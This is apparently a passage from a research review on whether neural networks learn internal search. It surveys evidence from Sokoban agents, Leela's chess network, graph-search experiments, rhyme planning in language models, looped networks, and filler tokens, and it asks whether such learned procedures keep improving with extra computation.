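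Every Sokoban level has a new layout, and a single bad push can make it unsolvable. Sokoban is therefore close to Vendrov's exception for mazes that change every time, and finding planning there does not contradict the argument that heuristics do better where a task has regularities to exploit. Heuristics are also enough for most ordinary Sokoban levels. The DRC(1,1) that Guez and colleagues used to select the medium levels ran one layer once per move, with no memory of earlier moves, and still solved about 95% of ordinary levels, so planning may have helped mainly on the rest.

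The network's design also helps. Its memory has one cell per square, which suits it to storing a route, and weights that act on neighbouring squares can extend that route. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid with a standard recurrent memory, the success rate on ordinary levels fell to 74%.

Reducing the computation per move weakened the planning but did not eliminate it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a DRC(1,1) with its memory intact also stores a plan, refines it during thinking steps and walks in circles at the start of levels. Its plans were less accurate than those of DRC(3,3), especially for distant moves. It seems to do the same work as DRC(3,3) over more moves, which is possible only because its memory carries over between moves.

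A comparison network, a ResNet, has no such memory. It passes each picture through a fixed series of layers and starts afresh at the next move. It solved 98% of ordinary levels and 59% of medium ones, compared with 99% and 77% for DRC(3,3). Probes could still decode a plan from its activity, predicting box moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The plan formed over the early and middle layers and did not improve from one move to the next. The ResNet cannot use thinking steps because running it again on the same picture repeats the same computation.

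## Look-ahead in networks that run a fixed number of layers

A network that runs each of its layers once per decision does a fixed amount of computation, set by its architecture. The ResNet trained on Sokoban was such a network, and researchers could still use probes to read a plan from its activations. Chess is a harder test because an opponent's replies can upset any plan. The chess network that researchers have studied most closely was built to win games, not for experiments.

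### Reading future moves from a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network takes one position, passes it through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. Also playing without search, a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above those of most amateurs but below those of the best human players.

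The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and in every layer 24 components called attention heads copy information between squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store a future move on the square where the piece would land. They count each player's turn as one move, so the 1st move is the one the network chooses now, the 2nd is the opponent's reply, and the 3rd is the network's next move.

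"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. It drops every puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network gave any of the player's correct moves more than a 10% probability. It keeps the rest only if the full network gave each correct move at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remain. Simple rules tend to fail in these positions, so the results can show that look-ahead happens but not how often it happens in ordinary play.

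The main test, activation patching, has four steps:

1. Make an altered copy of the puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change must ruin the winning move according to the full network while hardly affecting the small network's output.
2. Run the full network on the altered copy and record its activity.
3. Run it on the original puzzle, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with those recorded from the altered copy.
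4. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the odds of the correct move fall.

If the odds fall sharply, that square held information the network needed at that layer. The researchers measured the fall in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the correct move's probability and the combined probability of all other moves. At layer 10, replacing the landing square of the 3rd move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, which excluded the altered square and the landing square of the 1st move, averaged only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

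The important square was the altered square in early layers, the landing square of the 3rd move in the middle layers, and the landing square of the 1st move in late layers. One attention head in layer 12 accounts for part of this shift. A single number, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, controls how much the head copies from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

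The researchers also found heads that follow the way particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with longer continuations, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the 3rd move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do once it got there.

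A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. The effects they measured were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The two squares were the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the player sacrificed a piece and the opponent took it, compared with 47% of the original collection.

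### How far ahead and over how many lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the 5th move changed the odds of the correct 1st move in most types of five-move puzzle. For the 7th move, a probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network. The 7th move, which is the player's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of this network's look-ahead.

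Cruz also collected 609 puzzles to test whether the network compares lines. In each puzzle, two first moves were about equally good, and the network gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network considers the prospects of each line when choosing between them. This fits the definition of internal search, though on a very small scale, with two lines of three moves each.

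The mechanism also depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player then moved elsewhere. It mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer was more active in longer lines that didn't end in checkmate. In puzzles where all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

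This looks more like a set of specialised search procedures than a single one. However, the head in layer 12 responded to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Reusing one head like this would be unexpected if the network had learned a separate rule for each depth. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not show whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

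### Solutions that the last layers override

Look-ahead can also work without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move Leela's network would choose after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing the activity to the part of the network that selects moves. The resulting players were rated 609 after the first layer, 1,117 after the twelfth, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the last.

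These figures form a rough performance profile across layers, which is still rising steeply at the last layer. The profile probably understates the middle layers, whose activity may not yet be in a form that the move selector can use. Even so, it gives little sign that this network could perform as well with fewer layers.

Sandmann and colleagues then found puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using the same difficulty filters as Jenner and colleagues. Nearly half end in checkmate.

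The researchers repeated the patching, the test of the head in layer 12 and the probing on forgotten puzzles, where a middle layer finds the right move but the network's final output does not rank it first. They found the same patterns as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, which suggests that the middle layer finds the move through look-ahead rather than luck. The probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still the network's first choice after the attention step of the last layer and lost first place only in the final processing step.

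The moves that disappear have something in common. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaces a forcing move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected that it had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. To measure such preferences they used scores from an older version of Stockfish for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, the preference at a given layer is

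Σ p(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, while late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the override, researchers adjusted the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

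The test supports the explanation but probably overstates how often the network had already found a solution without playing it. With the adjustment, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often bold, so an adjustment that makes bold moves more likely would help even where the network had not worked out a solution.

Leela's network learns to predict which moves a tree search will examine most. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the winning move, so the training target was not at fault. Positions like these were probably too rare in training to correct the network's preference for safety. A designer who judged the network only by its moves would therefore underestimate how much it looks ahead.

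### Strong play without a tree search

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still describe the network as a large collection of heuristics. One rule might recognise a sacrifice that forces a capture and opens a line for the rook, another a knight move that attacks two pieces at once. The patching results are evidence against rules that use only the present position, because the network stores later moves and depends on them, but each rule could still contain two or three future moves. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where relying on familiar patterns should fail more often than following moves and their consequences.

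A network's playing strength does not show whether it looks ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16 would score each legal move. The training data contained 15.3 billion scores, each from a 50-millisecond Stockfish search. Without tree search, the transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs.

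Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain their transformer's play, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. They conclude that a transformer can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's search. But they measured only its predictions and play, and a network can approximate Stockfish's results without working like Stockfish. Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may also look ahead internally.

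The program also does a little searching. It runs the transformer once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, then uses a few lines of ordinary code to compare the predicted values and play the move with the highest one.

Heuristics can sometimes replace a very long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a later network from Leela's developers that found the only drawing move in a position leading to a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. A search may have to follow dozens of moves to establish that the stronger side can't make progress, while a network that knows the arrangement by its shape can recognise the draw in one pass.

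Both kinds of network learned from the output of a search, Stockfish's in one case and Leela's own tree search in the other. The Sokoban network learned from reward alone, so it is stronger evidence that look-ahead arises when nobody trains for it. But the chess networks' training data included only the results of the search, not its steps, so they had to learn their own way to predict those results within 15 or 16 layers.

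### Why longer searches are hard to learn

Finding a path through a graph is a cleaner test than chess because researchers can make every shortcut useless. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* gave small transformers a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next point on the path. A problem's difficulty is its look-ahead, the number of steps the network must search before the right choice is clear.

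The choice of training examples largely determined whether a six-layer network learned to search. Random graphs rarely require more than one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on longer problems, including lengths it had occasionally seen. Another network was trained on graphs that ruled out shortcuts and spread the look-ahead evenly up to 20 steps, and it was nearly perfect on every kind of graph in the test. This agrees with Vendrov's exception for tasks with few regularities, since the network learned to search when no simpler method would work.

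When trained on searches of up to 12 steps, the network could handle 13 and 14 steps but nothing longer. Letting models write out the steps of a search made the task easier to learn, and each step then needed only a fixed number of layers, but large graphs remained difficult.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) examined models that learn only from whether their final answer was right, with no help on the early steps. Each graph has several arms of equal length that meet at a centre, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The model has to name the first point on that arm. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the arms, so the model must trace the links all the way. Each model trained on arms of one length.

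| Model | Longest arm it learned to solve in one pass |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt only | 7 steps |

A model counted as successful if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms, which is a generous standard. Xu and colleagues also examined the small transformer's attention and found that when it succeeded with three or more arms, it mostly traced the path backward from the goal to the centre. Giving it more layers did not raise the limit.

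The language models trained on arms of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Models trained on five steps could solve arms of up to eight, so their layers could carry out the longer search, but training on the longer problems alone did not teach them to do it. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* avoided this difficulty by mixing short problems with long ones, so that a network could learn a short search first and then extend it.

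Hubinger and colleagues warned that much of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves the score at all. These experiments show how that can happen. On a five-link arm, a procedure that traces only three links back from the goal stops one point short of the answer and still has to guess, so tracing those three links doesn't improve its score. Natural tasks often include easier cases. Chess positions with a checkmate in one move, for example, reward a network for looking one step ahead before it can look further.

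### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model also runs a fixed number of layers for each token. If it chooses a line's last word before writing its first, it has looked ahead without writing down a plan. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this when it completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". At the line break between them, the model's internal activity already represented both "rabbit" and "habit".

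The researchers then suppressed the activity representing "rabbit", and the model often ended the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. When they instead activated one of two unrelated words in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found a representation of the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

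Researchers have since disagreed about how common this is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activity between first lines with two different rhyme sounds, then added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. This changed both the final rhyme and the words leading up to it. They conclude that such planning is universal in models of this kind.

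Their method often worked best on the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. Changing the activity there may only change which word the model rhymes with when it reaches the end, rather than a rhyme it has planned. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate these two possibilities by comparing that word with the line break after it. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme.

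In Gemma-3-27B, this intervention produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. Those two models carry information about the rhyme at the line break but seem to go back to the original rhyming word when they need the rhyme. Probe accuracy alone would have suggested that all three models planned in the same place.

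*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition. A representation of a future word counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. The simplest test gives the model a sentence describing someone who handles financial records, cut off just before the article. To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent "accountant" already.

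Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Making those features five times as strong made "an" much more likely in cases they had got wrong.

The same models did much less planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. They were just as likely to reach that rhyme from the original wording as from the wording written under the change, so the change had not led them to choose words that set up the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have separate mechanisms for separate tasks rather than a general planner, and that these mechanisms depend on how common and useful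 each task was in training.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so larger models may plan further. So far, researchers have seen look-ahead over about one line of verse. A model with "rabbit" and "habit" active together is in a sense comparing candidate answers, but this is far from a search through many plans.

### Search inside a network and search around it

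Like the Sokoban ResNet, Leela's network gains nothing from a second run on the same position. Information about the 3rd move reaches the 1st move's square at about layer 12, which leaves three layers to use it. Leela's network can't repeat its layers as some networks can, so its developers would have to add layers and retrain it to make it look further ahead in a single pass.

Another program can also call the network many times. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) calls this external planning, in which an outer loop searches over sequences of steps that the model generates. Leela's tree search is an outer search of this kind. It starts from the current position and follows moves that have worked well so far or to which the network assigns a high probability. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network to estimate who will win and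 uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. After many rounds, it plays the move it has visited most.

Each round gives the network a new position, so all 15 layers do new work. Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of using the same kinds of network, and rated them in a tournament:

| Engine | Network picks the move | Network rates each possible next position | 400 rounds of tree search |
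|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's first and last columns differ by 566 rating points. By the usual formula, the version with tree search would take about 96% of the points in a match between the two. Outer search also corrects some of the network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine solved forgotten puzzles when given enough rounds. It needed more rounds than it would have using the second-to-last layer's move preferences, because the final layer steered the search away from the winning move.

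A designer can see an outer search in the code, count its rounds and set a limit, but look-ahead inside the network has no such counter, and researchers had to use patching and probing to find it. Leela's network also learns from the results of its tree search, so some of what the search discovers becomes available to the network in a single pass. Sandmann and colleagues see a parallel in language models trained to reason by generating many written solutions and reinforcing those that reach the right answer.

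Written reasoning also lets a language model solve problems it can't solve in one pass. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each step backward from the goal, the models solved arms of 20 steps, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

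## Whether learned procedures improve with more computation than they were trained on

Internal search makes faster machines a concern only if performance keeps improving with more computation than was used in selection. The Sokoban network kept improving for a few extra thinking steps. Researchers have run similar tests on networks that solve mazes, answer questions and complete puzzles, in one case with a hundred times as many rounds as in training.

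### Performance on both sides of the training budget

The test keeps a trained network's weights fixed, so the network cannot learn anything new, and changes only the number of rounds it runs before answering. If the base optimizer selected the network with a budget of R rounds, the researcher measures its accuracy with fewer than R rounds, with R, and with more than R. This gives a performance profile that extends past the training budget.

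| Shape of the curve | What the program probably does |
|---|---|
| Flat throughout | Ignores the later rounds, or finishes in the first |
| Rises, then stays level | Finishes its work and holds the answer |
| Rises, then falls | Relies on a set number of rounds, or gradually corrupts its answer |
| Still rising past R | Repeats a useful step that the budget cut short |

How performance changes with more computation also depends on the problems. A route-finder that examines more junctions each round soon stops improving on a map of a small town but keeps improving on a map of Europe. A program tested only on problems like those in training can therefore seem unable to benefit from more computation when those problems are just too easy to need it, so the test needs harder problems as well.

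Training a new network for each budget is different from giving a trained network more computation. In *Thinker* (2023), Chung, Anokhin and Krueger did both with a network that played Sokoban and could try out moves in a separate, learned model of the game. With a planning length of 20, the network made 19 imagined moves before each real one, and it had to learn which moves to imagine and when to start again from the current position. It solved 95% of levels after 50 million real moves of training. A hand-written tree search using the same model needed 1,280 simulations per move to do as well.

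When Chung and colleagues varied the planning length of the finished network, planning still improved its results significantly at the end of training. They also trained separate networks with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 planning steps, and 10 steps were enough for the best performance. Because each of these networks could adapt to its own planning length during training, the second experiment does not show how a network trained with 10 steps would perform with 20. The design may also limit how well such a network can use the extra steps. Its input includes the current step number, so it can learn habits for particular steps, and a longer plan would contain step numbers that never occurred in training.

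### Mazes larger than the training mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, built networks that repeat one block of four layers with the same weights. They trained the networks on 50,000 9-by-9 mazes and tested them on 13-by-13 mazes, counting an answer as correct only if it marked the whole path exactly. Networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes with 20 rounds and more than 70% with five extra.

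These figures hide any later decline, because the researchers used the answer from whichever round the network was most confident in. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, found that such networks often lost correct answers when they ran for much longer, a problem they called overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it:

- *Recall* gives the network a fresh copy of the problem at every round, so errors in its memory cannot make it lose the maze.
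- *Progressive training* runs the network for a random number of rounds, treats the result as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution after a further random number. The network cannot tell how many rounds have passed, so it has to learn a step that helps at any stage.

They trained networks with at most 30 rounds, on 9-by-9 mazes or on 32-bit strings. In the string task, the network must output at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The table shows the best average accuracy on much larger problems, excluding networks that failed to learn the training problems.

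| Training | 59-by-59 mazes | 512-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0% |
| Progressive training only | 0% | 11% |
| Recall only | 83% | 96% |
| Both | 97% | 97% |

Accuracy on the mazes peaked after nearly 1,000 rounds and then stayed level. With 2,000 rounds, the networks solved 74 of 100 201-by-201-square mazes, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

The gain on chess puzzles was much smaller. The same two changes raised the best accuracy on puzzles slightly harder than those in training from 79% to 83%, and prevented the serious decline that other networks showed after about 70 rounds. On even harder puzzles, accuracy seemed to reach a limit. Harder chess puzzles may require knowledge that a network can't learn from easier ones, whereas repeating the same step can extend a path across a maze of any size.

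Bansal and colleagues also interrupted networks after 50 rounds and replaced their memory with that of a network working on another maze. Networks with recall still solved their original maze. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, found that networks whose results depended less on the starting state did better on harder problems. Encouraging this independence during training improved those results and penalising it worsened them, so the relationship is more than a correlation.

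### Gains from a method that compares nothing

Improvement with more computation is weak evidence of search, because any method that works in steps may need more of them on a larger problem. On the string task, Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted a network's confidence after each round and found that the network settled the bits in order from first to last. Longer strings took more rounds, even though there were no alternatives to compare.

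A maze can be solved without comparing routes by dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks off any square with only one way out, other than the start and the goal, until only the path is left. Longer dead ends take more rounds to fill. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, 2024) compared this method with a network from Bansal and colleagues on 143,000 mazes, and the outputs agreed on 98.8% of them.

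The network also failed in the same way as dead-end filling. In mazes with a loop, which offer more than one route, both left the whole loop in place, and running the network for more than 30 rounds did not help. With 3,000 rounds, the network solved every loop-free test maze up to 99 by 99 squares. But it failed on 28% of small mazes in which the start had more than one open neighbour, although dead-end filling works on such mazes.

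A network like this probably would not count as an internal search, because it erases squares until one answer remains. It would still solve larger mazes on a faster machine, so a designer who wants a program's abilities to stay fixed has to rule out more than search.

Extra rounds can also help for a while and then do harm. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied a simplified transformer that repeats one layer to find which points in a graph are connected. After training with three rounds on chains of four points, it identified every connection in chains of 16 points with six rounds, but made mistakes with fewer rounds or more. After t rounds, its internal table of connections is

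H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

P records each point's direct links. Raising it to the power 3^t carries that information 3^t steps along the graph, so each round triples the distance. E is a table in which every point looks equally connected to every other. Training changes only the number γ. If γ is one, more rounds only spread the information further. If γ is below one, more rounds also bring the resulting table closer to E, until separate groups of points look connected.

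Training sets γ below one whenever it uses too few rounds for the spreading to finish, because weakening the incomplete signal reduces the error at that point. If the factor in front of the graph's information is 0.9 after three rounds, it falls to 0.72 after four, 0.38 after five and 0.05 after six, so a bias that is barely visible after the number of rounds used in training soon dominates. Training with more rounds brings γ closer to one and widens the useful range, if training has enough time to find the best value. With limited computation, networks hardly learned at all when trained with six or eight rounds from the usual starting point in these experiments.

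### Language models that repeat their layers

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to a 3.5-billion-parameter language model. Two layers process the text, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers predict the next token. The block starts from a random state and receives the text again at every round. In training, the number of rounds varied randomly around an average of 32, with occasional much longer runs.

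On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model answered 57% correctly with 4 rounds per token, 66% with 8, 68% with 16 and 70% with 32. On a harder set, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 rounds when the model saw only the question, and after about 32 when the prompt also contained 25 to 50 worked examples. These results show that accuracy rises with more rounds and then levels off, but they mostly lie within the range used in training, so they are little evidence of gains far beyond the training budget.

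A network built to repeat a computation may not learn to make use of the repetition. After an earlier attempt at training, the same model predicted text equally well with 1 round or 32, because it had learned to ignore the state passed from one round to the next. Geiping and colleagues fixed this by changing how the layers scaled their activity and by using smaller training steps.

Later projects used far fewer rounds. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the Ouro models, which repeat their layers up to four times. *UpLoop* (2026) adds repetition to an existing language model, *dLoop* (2026) uses it in a model that writes by refining several tokens together, and *ARLoop* (2026) lets each round look back at the results of earlier ones. All four tested more rounds than they had used in training:

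| Source | Rounds in training | Result with more |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* | Up to 4 | Best scores at 3 to 5 rounds, lower by 6 to 8 |
| *UpLoop* | Up to 3 | Average score rises from 58.1 to 58.6 at 4 |
| *dLoop* | 0 to 3 extra | Level: 78.2% on a mathematics test at 3 extra, 78.4% at 5 |
| *ARLoop* | Up to 4 | No improvement in predicting text |

*ARLoop* gives the most reason to doubt continued gains, because it trained new parameters for the extra rounds and kept the rest of the model fixed. But unlike the maze experiments, none of these tests made the problems harder as the rounds increased. On ordinary text, four rounds may already provide most of the benefit of this kind of repetition. The effect of extra rounds also depends on the measure. The Ouro models' safety alignment kept improving past four rounds while their scores on other tests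 fell.

Two networks with the same design and training method can behave very differently. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some looped networks trained to add binary numbers remained accurate on numbers much longer than those in training, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer. A designer would therefore have to test each trained network.

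### What repeated layers cost

A base optimizer with one fixed budget may favor networks that avoid repetition. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares a language model that runs its layers four times with one of equal depth whose layers are all separate. After the same amount of training text, the repeating model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, meaning it gave the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. If memory is plentiful, separate layers are therefore slightly better at the training budget, but a network built from them has no ready way to use extra rounds of computation.

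When training examples are scarce, repeating computation can be the better choice. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 has 27 million parameters and repeatedly updates two internal states as it works on a puzzle. It solved 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the model's successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, reached 44.6% with at most 7 million parameters by using one network for both states.

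*Less is More* (2025) reports that cutting the successor model from four layers to two, while adding repetitions to keep the total computation about the same, raised accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 79.5% to 87.4%. The paper attributes the gain to less overfitting, since the larger network could memorise more of its small training set. The experiment supports the argument that limited capacity favours a reusable procedure, but it does not test extra computation, because the total hardly changed and each version was trained from scratch.

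### Extra tokens with no content

An ordinary language model cannot repeat its layers, but a user can give it more tokens to process before it answers. *Filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, contain no readable reasoning, but the model computes something at each one, and later tokens can use the results. Each filler token still passes through a fixed number of layers, as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out for similar "pause tokens". Filler therefore adds parallel computation rather than the longer chain of steps that repeated layers allow.

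Early commercial models did not benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it. In December 2025, Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested newer models on 907 fairly easy competition problems in mathematics and made them answer at once. The filler was a count from 1 up to the number shown:

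| Filler | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 41.1% | 20.5% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 44.0% | 20.8% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 41.2% | 20.9% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | 40.6% | 20.0% |

As the amount of filler increases, accuracy for the two Claude models rises and then levels off or falls, while GPT-4.1's barely changes. On generated arithmetic problems, using counting to 100 as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68%.

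In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains on small systems of equations. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. To learn what the models were computing, the researchers translated the models' internal activity at the filler dots into the tokens it most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer.

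Brauer and colleagues then copied the model's stored activity at the dots from one question to another that differed in a single fact. With 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, so it was using what it had stored there. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared through the layers in the same order as without filler, but across many positions. They conclude that this looks more like a single pass spread over more space than like written reasoning. That explains why the gains eventually stop, and it gives no sign that the model compares candidate answers.

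These models gained from filler without special training, but training a model to use filler does not reliably work. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried both reinforcement learning and training on examples with Qwen3-235B, and neither gave a benefit that lasted into testing.

### Training for an unknown number of rounds

Varying the number of rounds in training resembles Russell and Subramanian's uncertain deadline. Geiping and colleagues minimise

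Σ P(r) × (average error after r rounds)

where P(r) is the probability of stopping after r rounds. Like an uncertain deadline, this objective rewards a program that has a useful answer early and a better one later. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) continues the practice, with averages of 4, 8 and 32 rounds.

The theory also predicts that a network trained for a single deadline will do worse at others. In *dLoop*, a model trained only with two extra rounds had an accuracy of 71.7% without them, compared with 75.0% for the model trained on several depths. However, the model trained on several depths did slightly worse with three extra rounds than with two. *dLoop* suggests that the different depths pull the shared weights in different directions. Russell and Subramanian's procedures do not interfere with each other in this way, because each is a separate piece of code.

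The theory gives the base optimizer no reason to prefer a program that keeps improving past the longest deadline in the distribution. Yet the maze networks trained with at most 30 rounds were still improving after hundreds. This is probably because they apply the same weights every round, so a step that training has made useful at round 10 can be just as useful at round 500. This only works if the step doesn't depend on the round number. Geiping and colleagues found that giving the block the round number led to models that could not use extra rounds. The step in *ARLoop* also depends on the round number, because each round has separate parameters.

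A looped network, like the one that played Sokoban, can overwrite a correct answer, so it has to learn to leave correct answers unchanged. Progressive training gives it practice by starting some runs from a maze it has already solved. Recall seems to matter more, since networks with recall solved most of the 59-by-59 mazes even after training with a fixed number of rounds. A designer therefore cannot prevent gains from extra rounds later just by training with a fixed number.

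Penalizing running time reduced the gains from extra computation in a preliminary experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They weighted errors more heavily at later rounds to train the networks to finish early. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97% to 72%, and the maze networks solved none of the 59-by-59 mazes. They still solved 94% of the 33-by-33 mazes, which have 13 times the area of the training mazes.

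## Whether the learned procedures are general or tied to one task

A network that solves bigger mazes when it runs for longer may still be able to solve only mazes. For a designer who wants to avoid building an open-ended problem solver, that network is less of a concern than one that can plan for any goal. Vendrov and Wentworth used "search" to mean different things, so the evidence on whether learned procedures are general is hard to weigh without first defining the word.

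### Two meanings of "search"

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov defines a program as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates internally. Wentworth defines search only by a program's inputs and outputs. The program must accept a fairly broad range of problems and return a plan for each.

| Procedure | Evaluates many candidates (Vendrov) | Accepts a broad range of problems (Wentworth) |
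|---|---|---|
| A* | Yes | Yes, any two points on any map |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No, it calculates the answer directly | Only if systems of linear equations are a broad range |
| Table of travel times | No | No, only pairs of places on one map |
| A person planning a shopping trip | Barely, perhaps a few dozen | Yes |
| The Sokoban network | To some extent, since it compares routes | No, only Sokoban levels |

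Some of the entries in the last column are debatable. One participant in the discussion of Vendrov's post complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to cover lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. The reply was that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out the table of travel times, but it doesn't specify how many problems a method must handle to qualify.

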